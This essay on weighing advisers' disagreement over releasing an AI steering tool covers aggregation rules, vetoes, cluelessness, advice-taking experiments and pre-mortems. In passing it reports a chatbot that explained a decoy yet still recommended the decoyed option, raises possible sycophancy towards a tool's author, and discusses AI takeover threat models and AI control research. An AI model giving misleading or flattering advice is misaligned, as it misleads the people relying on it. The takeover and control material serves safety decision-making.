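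Sevilla's exceptions are more useful here than his default. He would average probabilities when they come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and use the median when some outliers are badly calibrated and can't easily be removed. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean using the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, while pooled odds give 3.2%. If the researcher thinks one of her advisers has the right threat model but can't tell which, she too should average the probabilities. If each adviser has seen part of the evidence on a shared question, pooled odds make more sense.

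Even then, no kind of average fully combines the evidence. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves that averages of this kind use information inefficiently whenever forecasters can disagree. Suppose two advisers both start at 50%, and independent pieces of evidence move one to 70% and the other to 80%. Someone who had both pieces would be at about 90%, but every average of 70% and 80% lies between them. Having the advisers exchange evidence can bring the researcher closer to the right answer than finding a better formula.

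She should choose a rule before she sees the answers. Sevilla warns against trying several rules and keeping the one whose result you like best, and the table shows how easy that would be.

### When one objection should decide

Whichever rule she chooses, the case against release depends almost entirely on the fifth adviser's probability of 0.9 and harm estimate of −8. The mean of the totals is +0.73 if he is excluded. If he is included, the mean would become positive if his probability fell below 0.49, but changing only his harm estimate, to −4, would raise it only to −0.1. The next step is therefore to ask him how he arrived at the two numbers, starting with the 0.9.

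His answer alone could justify stopping if it rests on information that the others lack and that persuades them. He may have worked with a government agency that wants this sort of tool, or know that a company has been trying to build one for purposes it doesn't advertise. To find out, the researcher passes on his reasons, with his permission, and asks everyone for new numbers. If the other four each raised their estimates by only ten percentage points, the median total would fall from +0.6 to zero. If they all came to share his estimate of 0.9, every total would be negative.

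Sometimes an adviser can't share the evidence behind his judgment, because it is confidential or because describing the danger would spread it. The researcher could ask a second adviser, whom the first trusts, to hear the evidence and report whether it changed her estimates. This is weaker than sharing the evidence with everyone, but better than either deferring to the first adviser or ignoring him.

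A single objection should also be enough to stop a project if it shows a large harm that nobody could undo. If the project is worth +3 when all goes well, a harm of −8 cancels that benefit at a probability of 27%. A harm of −80 cancels it at less than 4%, so the other advisers could think the objector is probably wrong and still have reason to stop. Similarly, in a discussion under his post, Sevilla preferred the mean for extinction-risk estimates that span many orders of magnitude, because it shows that a small chance of an extreme outcome dominates the result. He thought the priority should be to rule that chance out. The person who had asked him still preferred the median, and Sevilla would report both.

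Anyone can write down −80, however, so the objector has to describe how the harm would happen, why it would be so large, and why no later step would catch it. If others accept that this specific path is possible and can't show that it is very unlikely, the researcher should delay the release. She would lose some of the benefit by waiting, but she could still release the tool next year.

An objection should not decide whether the project goes ahead if it is only the low end of a range of opinions about the same facts, because the lowest of five noisy estimates is usually too low. The fourth adviser's objection looks like one of these. He has read what the others have read, he shares the first adviser's values, and his probability is a tenth higher than the third adviser's.

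The fifth adviser's total is harder to explain that way. It is six and a half points below the lowest of the other four, which lie within about two points of one another. He may know something the others don't, misunderstand the scale, have different values or be badly miscalibrated. Talking to him will usually reveal which of these is true, whereas applying a formula to the totals can't. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) makes the more general point that assessing experts' specific arguments becomes more important when they disagree about a project.

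Suppose he has no private information. He has read the same papers as the others but finds the power-seizure scenario far more convincing, and they keep their estimates after hearing him out. His view should still count, and if the researcher averages the estimates, it would still be enough to stop the release. But she has found no reason to let it decide the matter alone, so she can reasonably give it a fifth of the weight.

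### Changing the project

The researcher can also use the three numbers to see which part of the project to change. Almost all the harm here arises if A is true, so she can look for a version that removes that harm and keeps most of the benefit. Sharing the tool only with vetted safety researchers, or keeping it on her own server, might do this.

If such a restricted version had half the benefit of full release and a quarter of the harm, the five totals would be +1.0, +0.8, +0.6, +0.25 and −1.7. Four advisers would favour the project instead of three, and the mean would rise from −0.82 to +0.20. The median would stay at +0.6, so a researcher who looked only at the median would see no reason to prefer the restricted version.

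The best option depends on the probability of A. With the median values of −4 and +3, full release is best if A is less than 33% likely, restricted release is best between 33% and 60%, and shelving the tool is best above that. The median, mean and pooled-odds estimates of 40%, 46% and 48% all fall in the middle range, so all three rules favor restricted release, even though they gave different results for full release.

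These figures depend on how well the restrictions work. A vetted user might leak the code, and some advisers may think the most dangerous users would pass the vetting. The researcher should therefore ask all five advisers for new values rather than scale the old ones herself. She also shouldn't keep weakening the tool until nobody objects. The fifth adviser would approve a version with half the benefit only if it had less than a seventieth of the original harm, and insisting on his approval would bring back the veto rule.

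### Factual and moral disagreement

The value if A is true mixes a prediction with a moral judgment. The fifth adviser might have written −8 because he expects twice as much misuse as the others. Or he might expect the same amount of misuse but think a permanent dictatorship is twice as bad as they do. More evidence could in principle settle the first disagreement, but not the second.

Schmied's list of possible harms raises both factual and moral questions. Whether safety work speeds up AI development is a factual question, though a difficult one. His suggestion that a takeover by humans might be worse than a takeover by AI is partly moral, because it depends on both what the victors would do and how bad that would be. Harm to AI systems also raises both kinds of question, since people can disagree about whether those systems have experiences, and those who agree that they do can still disagree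 about how much the experiences matter.

The researcher can separate the two by splitting the value question. She first asks each adviser who would use the tool if she released it, for what, and how much likelier that would make each bad outcome. Then she asks how bad each outcome would be compared with the others. If the fifth adviser's −8 combines an ordinary prediction with a moral weight twice his peers', replacing his weight with theirs changes his total from −7.0 to −3.4. He still objects, mostly because of his factual claim that A is 90% likely.

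Advisers' factual estimates and moral weights need to be combined differently. Averaging predictions cancels some of their errors. Averaging moral weights may produce a fair compromise, but nobody can check it against an outcome. It seems more honest to calculate the project's net benefit under each set of weights. If the result is positive under all of them, or negative under all of them, the moral disagreement doesn't affect this decision. If the sign changes, the researcher has to decide whose values should govern a release that affects many people who had no say, and she has little reason to prefer her own values just because most of her friends share them.

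### What voting theory proves

Economists and computer scientists have studied votes in which the right choice depends on a fact that nobody can observe directly. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) models a group choosing between two options, accept and reject. The world is in one of two states, and each voter gets a private signal that gives some indication of which. A few voters always want to accept and a few always want to reject, but the rest want to accept in one state and reject in the other. The goal is to reach the *informed majority decision*, the option that would win if everyone knew the true state.

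If people simply vote according to their signals, a majority vote can give the wrong answer even in a huge group. Suppose everyone wants to release a tool unless A is true, and that 80% of people see a warning sign when A is true, but 60% see one even when A is false. If everyone who sees a warning votes against release, the majority opposes release in both cases. Blocking release only when at least 70% object would fix this, since 60% and 80% are easy to tell apart in a large group.

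Voters could also fix it themselves. If those who saw a warning still voted for release a quarter of the time, release would get 40% of the vote when A is true and 55% when it is false. Han and colleagues prove more generally that, as the number of voters grows, a pattern of voting almost certainly leads to the informed majority decision if and only if no group of voters could gain more than a negligible amount by changing their votes together. Such a pattern always exists, but voting by one's own signal, or as if one were the sole decider, works only in special cases.

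This result is encouraging, but voters have to know how common warning signs are in each state, and most people have never thought about correcting their votes for that. The proof also concerns very large groups that can't talk beforehand, so five advisers are too few. The three-number method makes the correction unnecessary, because each adviser reports a belief about the world and a judgment of the tool separately, and the researcher does the arithmetic. She can also ask what evidence each probability rests on, and may find that all five advisers are reacting to a warning sign that would appear in either state.

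The encouraging result depends on most voters wanting the same thing once they know the facts. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, landlords and tenants vote on a housing tax without knowing whether it will raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax if it raises rents, and tenants want it if it lowers them. Each side has evidence the other could use, but neither wants to help the other learn what the tax would do.

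A bare majority is then not enough. Suppose that residents get a sign of rising rents 75% of the time if the tax would raise them, and 50% of the time if it would lower them. At best, the larger side can get 60% of its members to vote for the right option in both cases. The smaller side can vote as a block for either option. To win in both cases, that 60% must outnumber everyone else, so the larger side must make up more than five sixths of the group. If it is smaller than that, no stable pattern of voting exists. Deng and colleagues also design a method that sometimes works with a smaller majority, and they prove that under mild assumptions no method can work with a smaller majority than that method needs.

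The equivalent among the researcher's advisers would be two people who agree that the tool makes a human takeover more likely and an AI takeover less likely, but disagree about which is worse. Learning more about the tool's effects could make them disagree more. Each would also have a reason to exaggerate his numbers. If the researcher takes the mean, an adviser can shift it as far as he likes this way, while the median limits what he gains. Friends giving advice are probably more honest than the coalitions in the model, but the model's result is still a good reason to find out early whether the advisers want the same thing.

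### Whether anyone can estimate the sign

Everything so far assumes that rough numbers are better than none. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) rejects this for people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in time. DiGiovanni argues that it is sometimes right to say that one outcome is neither more likely than another, nor less likely, nor equally likely. Philosophers call a person *clueless* about an action when nothing they know supports calling its overall effect good, bad or neutral.

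DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies this to AI safety. People haven't thought of many of the ways their actions could matter, and those they have thought of may be a biased sample. He therefore represents their beliefs by a range of probabilities and values instead of a single set. He counts one action as better than another only if it does better on every combination in the range.

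DiGiovanni's worked example is research on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad goals. In two of his cases, the research makes a takeover by rogue AI two percentage points less likely and a future run by benevolent people one point more likely. He sets the value of the rogue-AI future at 0.7. If the benevolent future is worth 2.0, the research has a value of +0.0058. If it is worth 0.2, because people might reflect poorly before permanently fixing their values, the research has a value of −0.0122. In other cases, the sign changes because the research makes companies complacent or affects the chance of some other catastrophe. DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers. He argues that nobody has grounds for choosing narrower ranges, and that averaging across them would only hide another arbitrary choice.

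By that standard, we can't reach a verdict on the tool from the five advisers' answers, because some totals are positive and others negative. Informed people with the same aims disagree about whether to accept the standard. Jesse Clifton stepped down in 2025 as head of a research group that works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, because he had come to think its work might as easily increase suffering as reduce it. *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* reports that the group's other conceptual researchers had reached a similar view, while the remaining staff and the board had not.

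In August 2026, an online forum held a competition for replies to DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 essays. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) describes the winners. Elliott Thornley, who came first, argues that even someone with very imprecise beliefs can rule out some options. Suppose that a badly designed restriction kept half of the tool's harm and only a sixth of its benefit. With the median values, a lottery with a 30% chance of full release and a 70% chance of shelving the tool would do better however likely A is, so the researcher can reject that restriction without estimating that probability. Thornley would then choose an option that is the single best on at least one reasonable view. Clifton, one of the judges, replied that this is weak support for an option, because it may look terrible on another reasonable view.

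Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects to the all-or-nothing standard. If 99 reasonable views favour an action and one opposes it, DiGiovanni's rule gives the same answer as it would for an even split. The objection is a good one, and it also applies to veto rules. Vinding prefers a graded measure, such as the distance between the midpoints of two options' ranges, divided by the sum of their half-widths. But this measure is also sensitive to outliers. Treating the five totals as a range gives release a score of −0.63 compared with doing nothing, and leaving out the fifth adviser changes it to +0.52.

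A third prize-winning essay defends *bracketing*, which means ignoring the effects one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In the essay's version, the decision-maker considers each affected person separately and ignores those for whom the effect is unclear. DiGiovanni, another of the judges, thought the essay strengthened the case for this approach but doubted that the approach would yield definite recommendations in practice. The competition did little to change the three judges' minds, but this is weak evidence for cluelessness, since DiGiovanni wrote the argument being challenged and Clifton had changed jobs because of it.

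Another reply is that people act sensibly in everyday life without knowing everything that could follow. DiGiovanni accepts this, because in ordinary matters any reasonable set of estimates gives the same answer. His argument is therefore strongest against claims about the whole future and weaker against narrow ones. The researcher asked her advisers about only the next 20 years. They still disagree about whether the project would help or harm, but she can reduce that disagreement by finding out what the fifth adviser knows, which she couldn't do if the question were about events a million years away.

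Cluelessness also doesn't support a veto. DiGiovanni doesn't treat inaction as a safe default, and on his view, concern for the distant future gives the researcher no more reason to shelve the tool than to release it. If she accepts his argument, she has to decide on other grounds, such as the effects she can foresee over the next few years and what she owes to the people who would use the tool or have it used against them.

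## Experiments on acting alone and taking advice

In experiments, people barely become more cautious as the number of people who could act grows, although someone who understands the unilateralist's curse should. People who get advice typically move about a third of the way towards it, so consulting others corrects fewer mistakes than it could.

### The two-box game

Lewis and colleagues studied cases in which any member of a group can bring about an event for everyone, which they call *imposing* it. Their real-world example is the team that synthesised and published the horsepox genome, though other researchers might have refrained for fear of misuse. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 people and three supplementary experiments with 847. Everyone in a group had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers,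 lawyers and judges answered questions about imagined scenarios, while members of the public played games for money.

Baldava's *Unilateralist* reproduces one of the games as a computer simulation. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one player insists on B. Each player privately receives a clue that points to one of the boxes. The clue's strength, between 51% and 100%, is the chance that it is right. Each player has also committed to a bar, the lowest strength at which she will act on a clue. If any player's clue points to B and meets her bar, the group opens B, whatever the other clues were.

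Opening B corresponds to releasing the steering tool, and opening A to holding it back. A player on her own should insist on B whenever her clue points there. With other players, she should allow for what their silence would reveal, so the equilibrium bar, which no player gains by abandoning alone, rises steeply with the size of the group. Baldava's approximations to the experimental data suggest that people's actual bars hardly rise at all:

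| Players | People's average bar, 1-cent prize | People's average bar, $1 prize | Equilibrium bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| 10 | 76% | 80% | 90% |
| 30 | 76% | 81% | 95% |
| 100 | 78% | 83% | 98% |

Going from three players to a hundred raises the average bar by about two and a half points, though it should rise by 23. With a 1-cent prize in box A, these approximations imply that at least one player wrongly insists on B 21% of the time in a group of three, 54% in a group of ten, and almost always in a group of a hundred. If everyone used the equilibrium bar, this would happen about 18%, 10% and 2% of the time.

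People also vary widely around these averages. In the simulation, individual bars for acting have a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so the least cautious of ten players will typically act on a clue that is only about 55% likely to be right. A warning that makes most people more careful may do little good if it doesn't reach that player.

Baldava wrote the simulation for a course, and its formulas are a simplified fit, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The general pattern agrees with Lewis and colleagues' report that people often impose an event when their own information makes it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others may know more.

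### Shrinking from sole responsibility

With three players and a $1 prize, the average bar in the table is higher than the equilibrium bar, so people are slightly too cautious. This fits Lewis and colleagues' other finding that people avoid being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome. This *responsibility aversion* sometimes leads them to turn down an event that looks good to them. It usually isn't strong enough to offset their readiness to act on slight evidence, so overall they still impose too often. But when only a few people can act, and they know the stakes are high, responsibility aversion reduces the excess.

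A researcher who is nervous about releasing her tool, and believes that only two other people could build it, may therefore be cautious enough already, and a veto rule would make her more cautious. If dozens of people could release something similar, the curse is stronger and she has more reason to distrust her own judgment, but she may also feel that the decision hardly rests with her.

Responsibility aversion is a poor safeguard because it depends on who would get the blame, not on how much harm the tool would do. Its effect on grave decisions is also unclear, because the larger prize in the game was a dollar and the professionals who considered more serious scenarios faced no consequences from their choices.

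*Kicking Yourself* (2025) reports that people feel more in control and more culpable when they go against their own inclination. Yet people who compare their options side by side expect to feel less culpable if things go wrong after they have followed someone else. If a researcher shelves a tool she believed in because a peer told her to, and later decides that the peer was wrong, she may blame herself more than if she had made the mistake unaided.

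### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists usually study advice with a simple task. A participant makes an estimate, such as the distance between two cities, then sees another person's estimate and may revise her own. The *weight of advice* is the share of the gap that she closes:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight a person gives to advice is zero if she ignores it and one if she adopts it. When she and her adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight is 0.5.

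*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 32% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Suppose a researcher thinks her tool is 80% likely to do good, and a peer says 40%. If she responded as these participants did, she would end up at about 67% if she expected poor advice from the peer, 65% if she had no particular expectation and 61% if she expected good advice. Giving both estimates equal weight would take her to 60%.

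The description of the adviser was the only characteristic that independently predicted the overall weight people gave to advice. Participants' age and gender made no difference, nor did how individualistic their culture was. Bailey and colleagues point out that people lose the benefit of averaging if they mistake accurate advice for poor advice, or trust a bad adviser with good credentials. The researcher risks the same mistake if the best objection to her tool comes from a student.

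With five advisers, she should move further. If all six people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, her own estimate deserves one sixth of the weight, so she should move 83% of the way towards the advisers' average. The studies in which people moved 48% include some that presented the advice as an average of several people's estimates. People therefore seem to give a group's opinion roughly the same weight as their own, when it often deserves much more.

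*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two proposed reasons for this reluctance. People may stay too close to their first answer, or they may discount an adviser because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. If the second is the main cause, an easy remedy is for the researcher to ask each peer to explain the number they gave.

An average weight may also misdescribe individuals. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives 0.3 as the typical figure, but notes Soll and Larrick's warning that such a mean can hide a mixture of responses. The mean would be 0.3 if everyone moved 30% of the way towards the advice, but also if seven people in ten ignored it and three adopted it completely. People who adopt advice completely replace their own error with the adviser's and get none of the benefit of averaging.

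Better information about advisers doesn't solve the problem. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Participants stated their answer and their confidence, saw the answer and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers, and then made a final decision. One adviser was 20% more accurate than the participant, and another was 20% less accurate. Others differed in how confident they were or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The researchers calculated the best possible decision on each trial given everything the participant knew.

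Participants relied more on better advisers, and advice generally improved their accuracy, but they fell well short of what was possible, especially with the best advisers. They gave too much weight to their own judgment and confidence, and they did not consistently use what they knew about an adviser when deciding on a particular trial. Both errors persisted when Zonca and colleagues told participants their own accuracy and the adviser's.

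This is another reason to choose a rule before seeing the answers. If the researcher has already decided to give her own estimate no more weight than anyone else's, she can't quietly discount a peer who disagrees with her.

### Like-minded advisers

Earlier research cited by Zonca and colleagues found that people give too much weight to opinions that confirm what they already believe. An adviser who shares the researcher's threat model may therefore influence her more than one who doesn't, while giving her less new information. If the researcher and adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error by 29%. The reduction is only 13% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 5% if the correlation is 0.8.

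Adding more advisers of the same kind soon stops helping. When n equally accurate advisers have errors with a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent advisers. At a correlation of 0.5, two advisers are worth 1.33 independent ones, three are worth 1.5 and five are worth 1.67. No number of them is ever worth more than two. At a correlation of 0.2, five advisers are worth 2.8.

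Expertise doesn't remove people's preference for evidence that agrees with them. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested 71 people who assess risks such as floods, nuclear accidents and terrorism for a European government, along with 118 master's students. The questions measured whether people test an idea by looking for evidence to confirm it rather than refute it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the analysts' average bias was above 0.35 on every test, and the students' was above 0.45. The analysts did no better on questions about national risk than on other subjects.

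A 40-minute session, which included an exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, reduced the bias in both groups. But all the participants attended the session, so some of the improvement may have come from having seen that kind of test before.

Both groups also rated themselves as less biased than the average person, and their self-ratings were unrelated to how biased they were. Drawing up a list of peers is also a search for evidence, although Heerma van Voss and colleagues didn't study how people choose advisers. The researcher probably can't tell by introspection whether her list is slanted, so it would be safer to ask someone who dislikes the project to name one or two of the people she consults.

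### Telling advisers what you think

The estimates in these experiments are usually independent of the participant's first answer. A researcher who begins by saying she thinks her tool would do a lot of good can't assume the same of the replies she gets, because her opinion may have affected them.

A trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that studies how people make decisions, gives some idea of how strong the pull could be. In the trial, described in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), BIT asked participants how many babies are born in the United States each day (about 9,900). Participants first said whether the answer was above or below a number, which was 100 for half of them and 50,000 for the rest. BIT told them the number was random, but among people who had no help, the higher number still raised the median estimate by about 24,000.

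Advisers who know the subject may resist this pull better than members of the public guessing at birth statistics. But the researcher's estimate isn't random, so advisers have good reason to take it into account. If they do, and she then averages their answers with hers, she counts her own opinion more than once.

She can avoid this by writing down her own number first, describing the tool neutrally, and collecting the advisers' numbers before she reveals hers. Afterwards she can use the formula above to calculate how much weight she gave their advice. If the weight is only 5%, she should ask herself why she consulted them.

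### Tasks with a known answer

Lewis and colleagues can say that people impose too often because the experimenters knew which box held the prize. Zonca and colleagues knew which way the dots moved and showed participants the right answer after every trial. A researcher who releases a steering tool may never learn whether it did more good than harm, so neither she nor anyone else can score her decision this way.

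When the right answer is unknown, an experimenter can measure how far somebody moved towards advice, but not whether she should have moved further. Suppose the researcher moves only a fifth of the way towards a peer's estimate. She may be overrating herself, or she may know more about the tool than he does. A laboratory experiment could distinguish these explanations by comparing both people's accuracy over many trials. No such record exists for projects that people disagree would help or harm, so nobody can test the assumption of equal accuracy behind the recommended weight of one half.

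Bailey and colleagues compared estimates that have one correct answer with subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts and ratings of services. When people knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they took more advice on the subjective or uncertain estimates. This suggests that people might be more open to advice about a disputed project than about the distance between two cities, but not that the advice would make them more accurate.

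The advice in these studies is also unusual. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* notes that the vast majority of them use opinions that people didn't offer to help with a decision. Most of the exchanges in Bailey and colleagues' data were also anonymous. The researcher's peers can explain themselves and answer questions, which should make their advice more useful. But they may be less candid because they want to stay on good terms with her, and an experiment with anonymous numbers can't detect that.

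The two-box game also leaves out differences in threat models and values, since all its players start from the same odds and want the same prize. The finding most likely to apply to disputed alignment projects is that people hardly adjust for the number of others who could act, because it doesn't depend on anybody knowing the right answer.

### Language models as advisers

BIT ran its trial mainly to find out whether a chatbot helps people avoid well-known biases. In August 2025 it recruited 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group had no help. Another could click to consult a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third saw the chatbot's advice by default, and the last saw a version that encouraged people to reflect instead of telling them what to choose.

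One scenario resembles the situation of a researcher who has already built her tool. Participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered them a better room for free. Half had paid the hotel a nonrefundable $300, and the other half had paid $30. The larger payment raised the share who kept the hotel room by 29 percentage points among people without a chatbot and by 16 points among people who saw the advice by default.

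In another scenario, a taxi driver had chosen a route that makes 11% of drivers late over one that makes 15% late. Without the advice, people who read that the passenger had missed his flight were 32 percentage points more likely to switch to the worse route than people who read that the trip had gone well. With the advice on display, the difference was 10 points. The random number shifted estimates of American births by about 24,000 without the advice and 2,000 with it.

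But each of these questions has a standard answer, which a chatbot can give by ignoring money already spent, comparing 11% with 15%, or recalling how many babies are born. It has no standard answer to whether a steering tool would make an AI catastrophe less likely.

The chatbot's advice did harm in a scenario about magazine subscriptions. A print subscription cost the same as a bundle of print and online access, so it served mainly to make the bundle look attractive. Adding this decoy pushed participants towards the bundle if they saw the chatbot's advice, but not if they were unaided. In BIT's own tests, the chatbot could correctly explain what the decoy was for and then recommend the bundle anyway. Advice like this is a particular risk for contested projects, where a plausible argument can lead to a wrong conclusion that nobody can check.

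One result from the chatbot that encouraged reflection may be more relevant. People are usually more willing to approve of diverting a train so that it kills one person instead of five than of pushing a man in front of it to save the five. Among participants who considered the diversion first, those with the reflective chatbot gave more consistent answers to the two questions. A chatbot that asks an adviser why they treat two similar harms differently could help them state their values more clearly, though consistent answers may still be wrong.

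The benefits didn't last once the chatbot was gone. When BIT gave everyone new scenarios about sunk costs and decoys, the groups didn't differ significantly. The effect sizes are also uncertain, because more people dropped out of the groups that saw advice, and those who left differed from those who stayed. In the unaided group, 94% finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who saw the advice by default and 65% of those with the reflective version. Newer models may give better advice than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

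BIT's participants had no projects of their own to defend, so the trial doesn't show whether a chatbot would tell an author what she hopes to hear. The researcher can test this herself. In one conversation, she describes the tool as her own and asks whether releasing it would do good. In another, she gives the same facts but says that a rival built the tool and that she wants to stop him. Li and Hai found that repeated answers from one model are nearly identical, so if the verdicts differ, the change of story is probably the cause. She should then ignore both. If the verdicts agree, they should still count as only one adviser's opinion. It may be more useful to ask the chatbot for objections that she can check or take to her peers.

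## Experiments on pre-mortems

A pre-mortem collects objections that people already have but haven't voiced. At a class in 2022, Klein let participants look over the agenda and then asked for comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott, who was there, had noticed oddities in the order of events and explained them away, without realising that Klein was already demonstrating how people keep objections to themselves (McDermott, 2023).

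### Klein's procedure

In the procedure Klein published in 2007, the team hears a briefing on the plan. The leader then asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed, and each person works alone to write down reasons for the failure, especially ones they would normally keep quiet for fear of being rude. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. The manager later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

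In one of Klein's examples, a man who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting for a military software project pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 guide from a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, allows up to 20 minutes for silent writing. It also recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project. For a disputed alignment project, someone with a different threat model would be a good choice. Koller and Lovallo advise against letting the project's champion run the session, so the researcher with the steering tool should ask somebody else to lead it.

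### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein's article cites one study, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989). They found that people who imagine an event has definitely happened give about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagine it might happen. They didn't assess whether the reasons were good.

Collins points out in *The premortem* that Klein describes the result differently, writing that imagining the event "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The word "correctly" has no basis in the study. Ten years later, EFCOG attached Klein's article to its guide and told contractors that the technique had increased the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. The guide thus presented a count of reasons as a measure of skill. Someone who would have listed ten reasons may list thirteen after a pre-mortem, but the extra three could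 all be worthless.

The 1989 study compared certainty with uncertainty, not failure with success. If certainty produces the extra reasons, a pre-mortem should still work when people imagine an event other than failure.

### What the trials found

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students in five groups to assess, in different ways, a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. According to Collins, the pre-mortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, reduced confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. The trial can't show whether either change in confidence was justified, because nobody knew how well the plan would have worked.

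When people dispute whether a project would help or harm, this recovery in confidence could mislead the project's author. She might finish the session reassured because every objection now has a remedy written beside it, even though nobody has checked that the remedies work.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) had a better standard of comparison. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, and to suggest changes. The plan came from a real case, so some of the risks were known to have occurred. A panel of senior academics scored the answers for creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, proposed more effective changes, and more often identified the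 serious risks that the real planners had missed.

This is the best evidence that a pre-mortem finds real problems and not just more of them. But the 101 participants could have formed at most 25 teams, and all the teams worked on the same plan. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the dissertation on this research, reports that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it was not superior on everything measured.

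The contractors' records are more extensive but harder to interpret. EFCOG counted 1,232 risks from 39 pre-mortems at a nuclear site in South Carolina, an average of 32 per session. Of the 425 risks later entered in the projects' official registers, 74% had come up in a pre-mortem. There was no comparison group, and the pre-mortem always came first, so its participants had the first chance to find the obvious risks.

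A trial at Michigan Technological University measured what people did after a pre-mortem. Fifty-two army cadets worked in small teams on six field challenges, using a short pre-mortem for half the challenges and their usual way of checking plans for the rest. *Premortem light* (2016), an early report on the trial that counted 48 cadets, reports that teams planned better, made fewer errors and fixated less on one approach when they used the pre-mortem. The pre-mortem took no extra time overall.

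In a laboratory experiment from the same research, 72 people assessed a plan for an engineering task, either by using a pre-mortem or by considering the worst case. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced, though they produced different kinds. In a third experiment, 82 people worked face to face on an unfamiliar plan and gave more reasons with the pre-mortem. The pre-mortem's advantage over other ways of thinking about failure therefore seems small or dependent on the task.

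The largest set of experiments, reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022), is the least encouraging. It consists of three studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set health goals, or solved anagrams. Some explained an imagined failure and others an imagined success. The rest either considered the outcome without assuming it was good or bad, or did no exercise.

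Gandhi and colleagues found that the pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to blame more of their imagined failure on things they couldn't control, such as luck or the weather. But they were no more likely to take steps to improve their results, such as doing research or revising a prediction.

Blaming luck for a bad basketball forecast may be fair. A researcher who imagines that her tool did harm can just as easily blame a reckless company or a hostile government, and she may be equally right. But she would then be leaving out her own decision to release the tool, which is the only part she controls. She should add to each story the choice she made that allowed the harm to happen.

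Teams may also identify a problem and not fix it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams with 68 members through a year-long project. In their pre-mortems, the teams gave an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, but few teams simplified their designs. The cadets may have done better because they carried out each plan soon after making it.

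### A prompt about harm

In the usual pre-mortem, participants explain why a project failed, which is the wrong question when people disagree about whether the project would help or harm. In the contractors' guide, participants imagine a project that is late and far over budget, with lawsuits and colleagues avoiding each other in the street. A steering tool that thousands of people adopt would be a success by that standard, even if it helped someone seize power.

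Klein's version could even make matters worse, because it is meant to strengthen the plan, and a stronger plan for a harmful tool does more harm. If a peer predicts that nobody will use the tool because it is too hard to install, for example, the researcher might write a better installer. The tool would then spread faster, which is an improvement only if it does more good than harm.

Klein's exercise also tends to come too late to affect whether a project goes ahead. Koller and Lovallo place it after that decision and describe it as a way to reduce risks, not to reconsider the decision. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), guessed that a pre-mortem on a plan people are about to adopt would usually improve the plan but not lead them to abandon it. So the researcher needs to hold her pre-mortem while she is still willing to drop the tool.

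She could give her advisers this prompt:

> It is twenty years from now. The tool steers AI models as well as its author hoped, and thousands of people use it. But the world is worse off than if she had never released it. Write down how that happened.

Advisers compare the outcome with a world in which she never released the tool, so they have to explain what the tool changed instead of listing every bad thing that AI might do.

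She should run the exercise once for each threat model, because a general prompt lets people write only about the danger they already fear. In a remark reproduced in *Quotes*, Karnofsky says that he worries about both AI and the wrong humans taking over, and that reducing one danger can increase the other.

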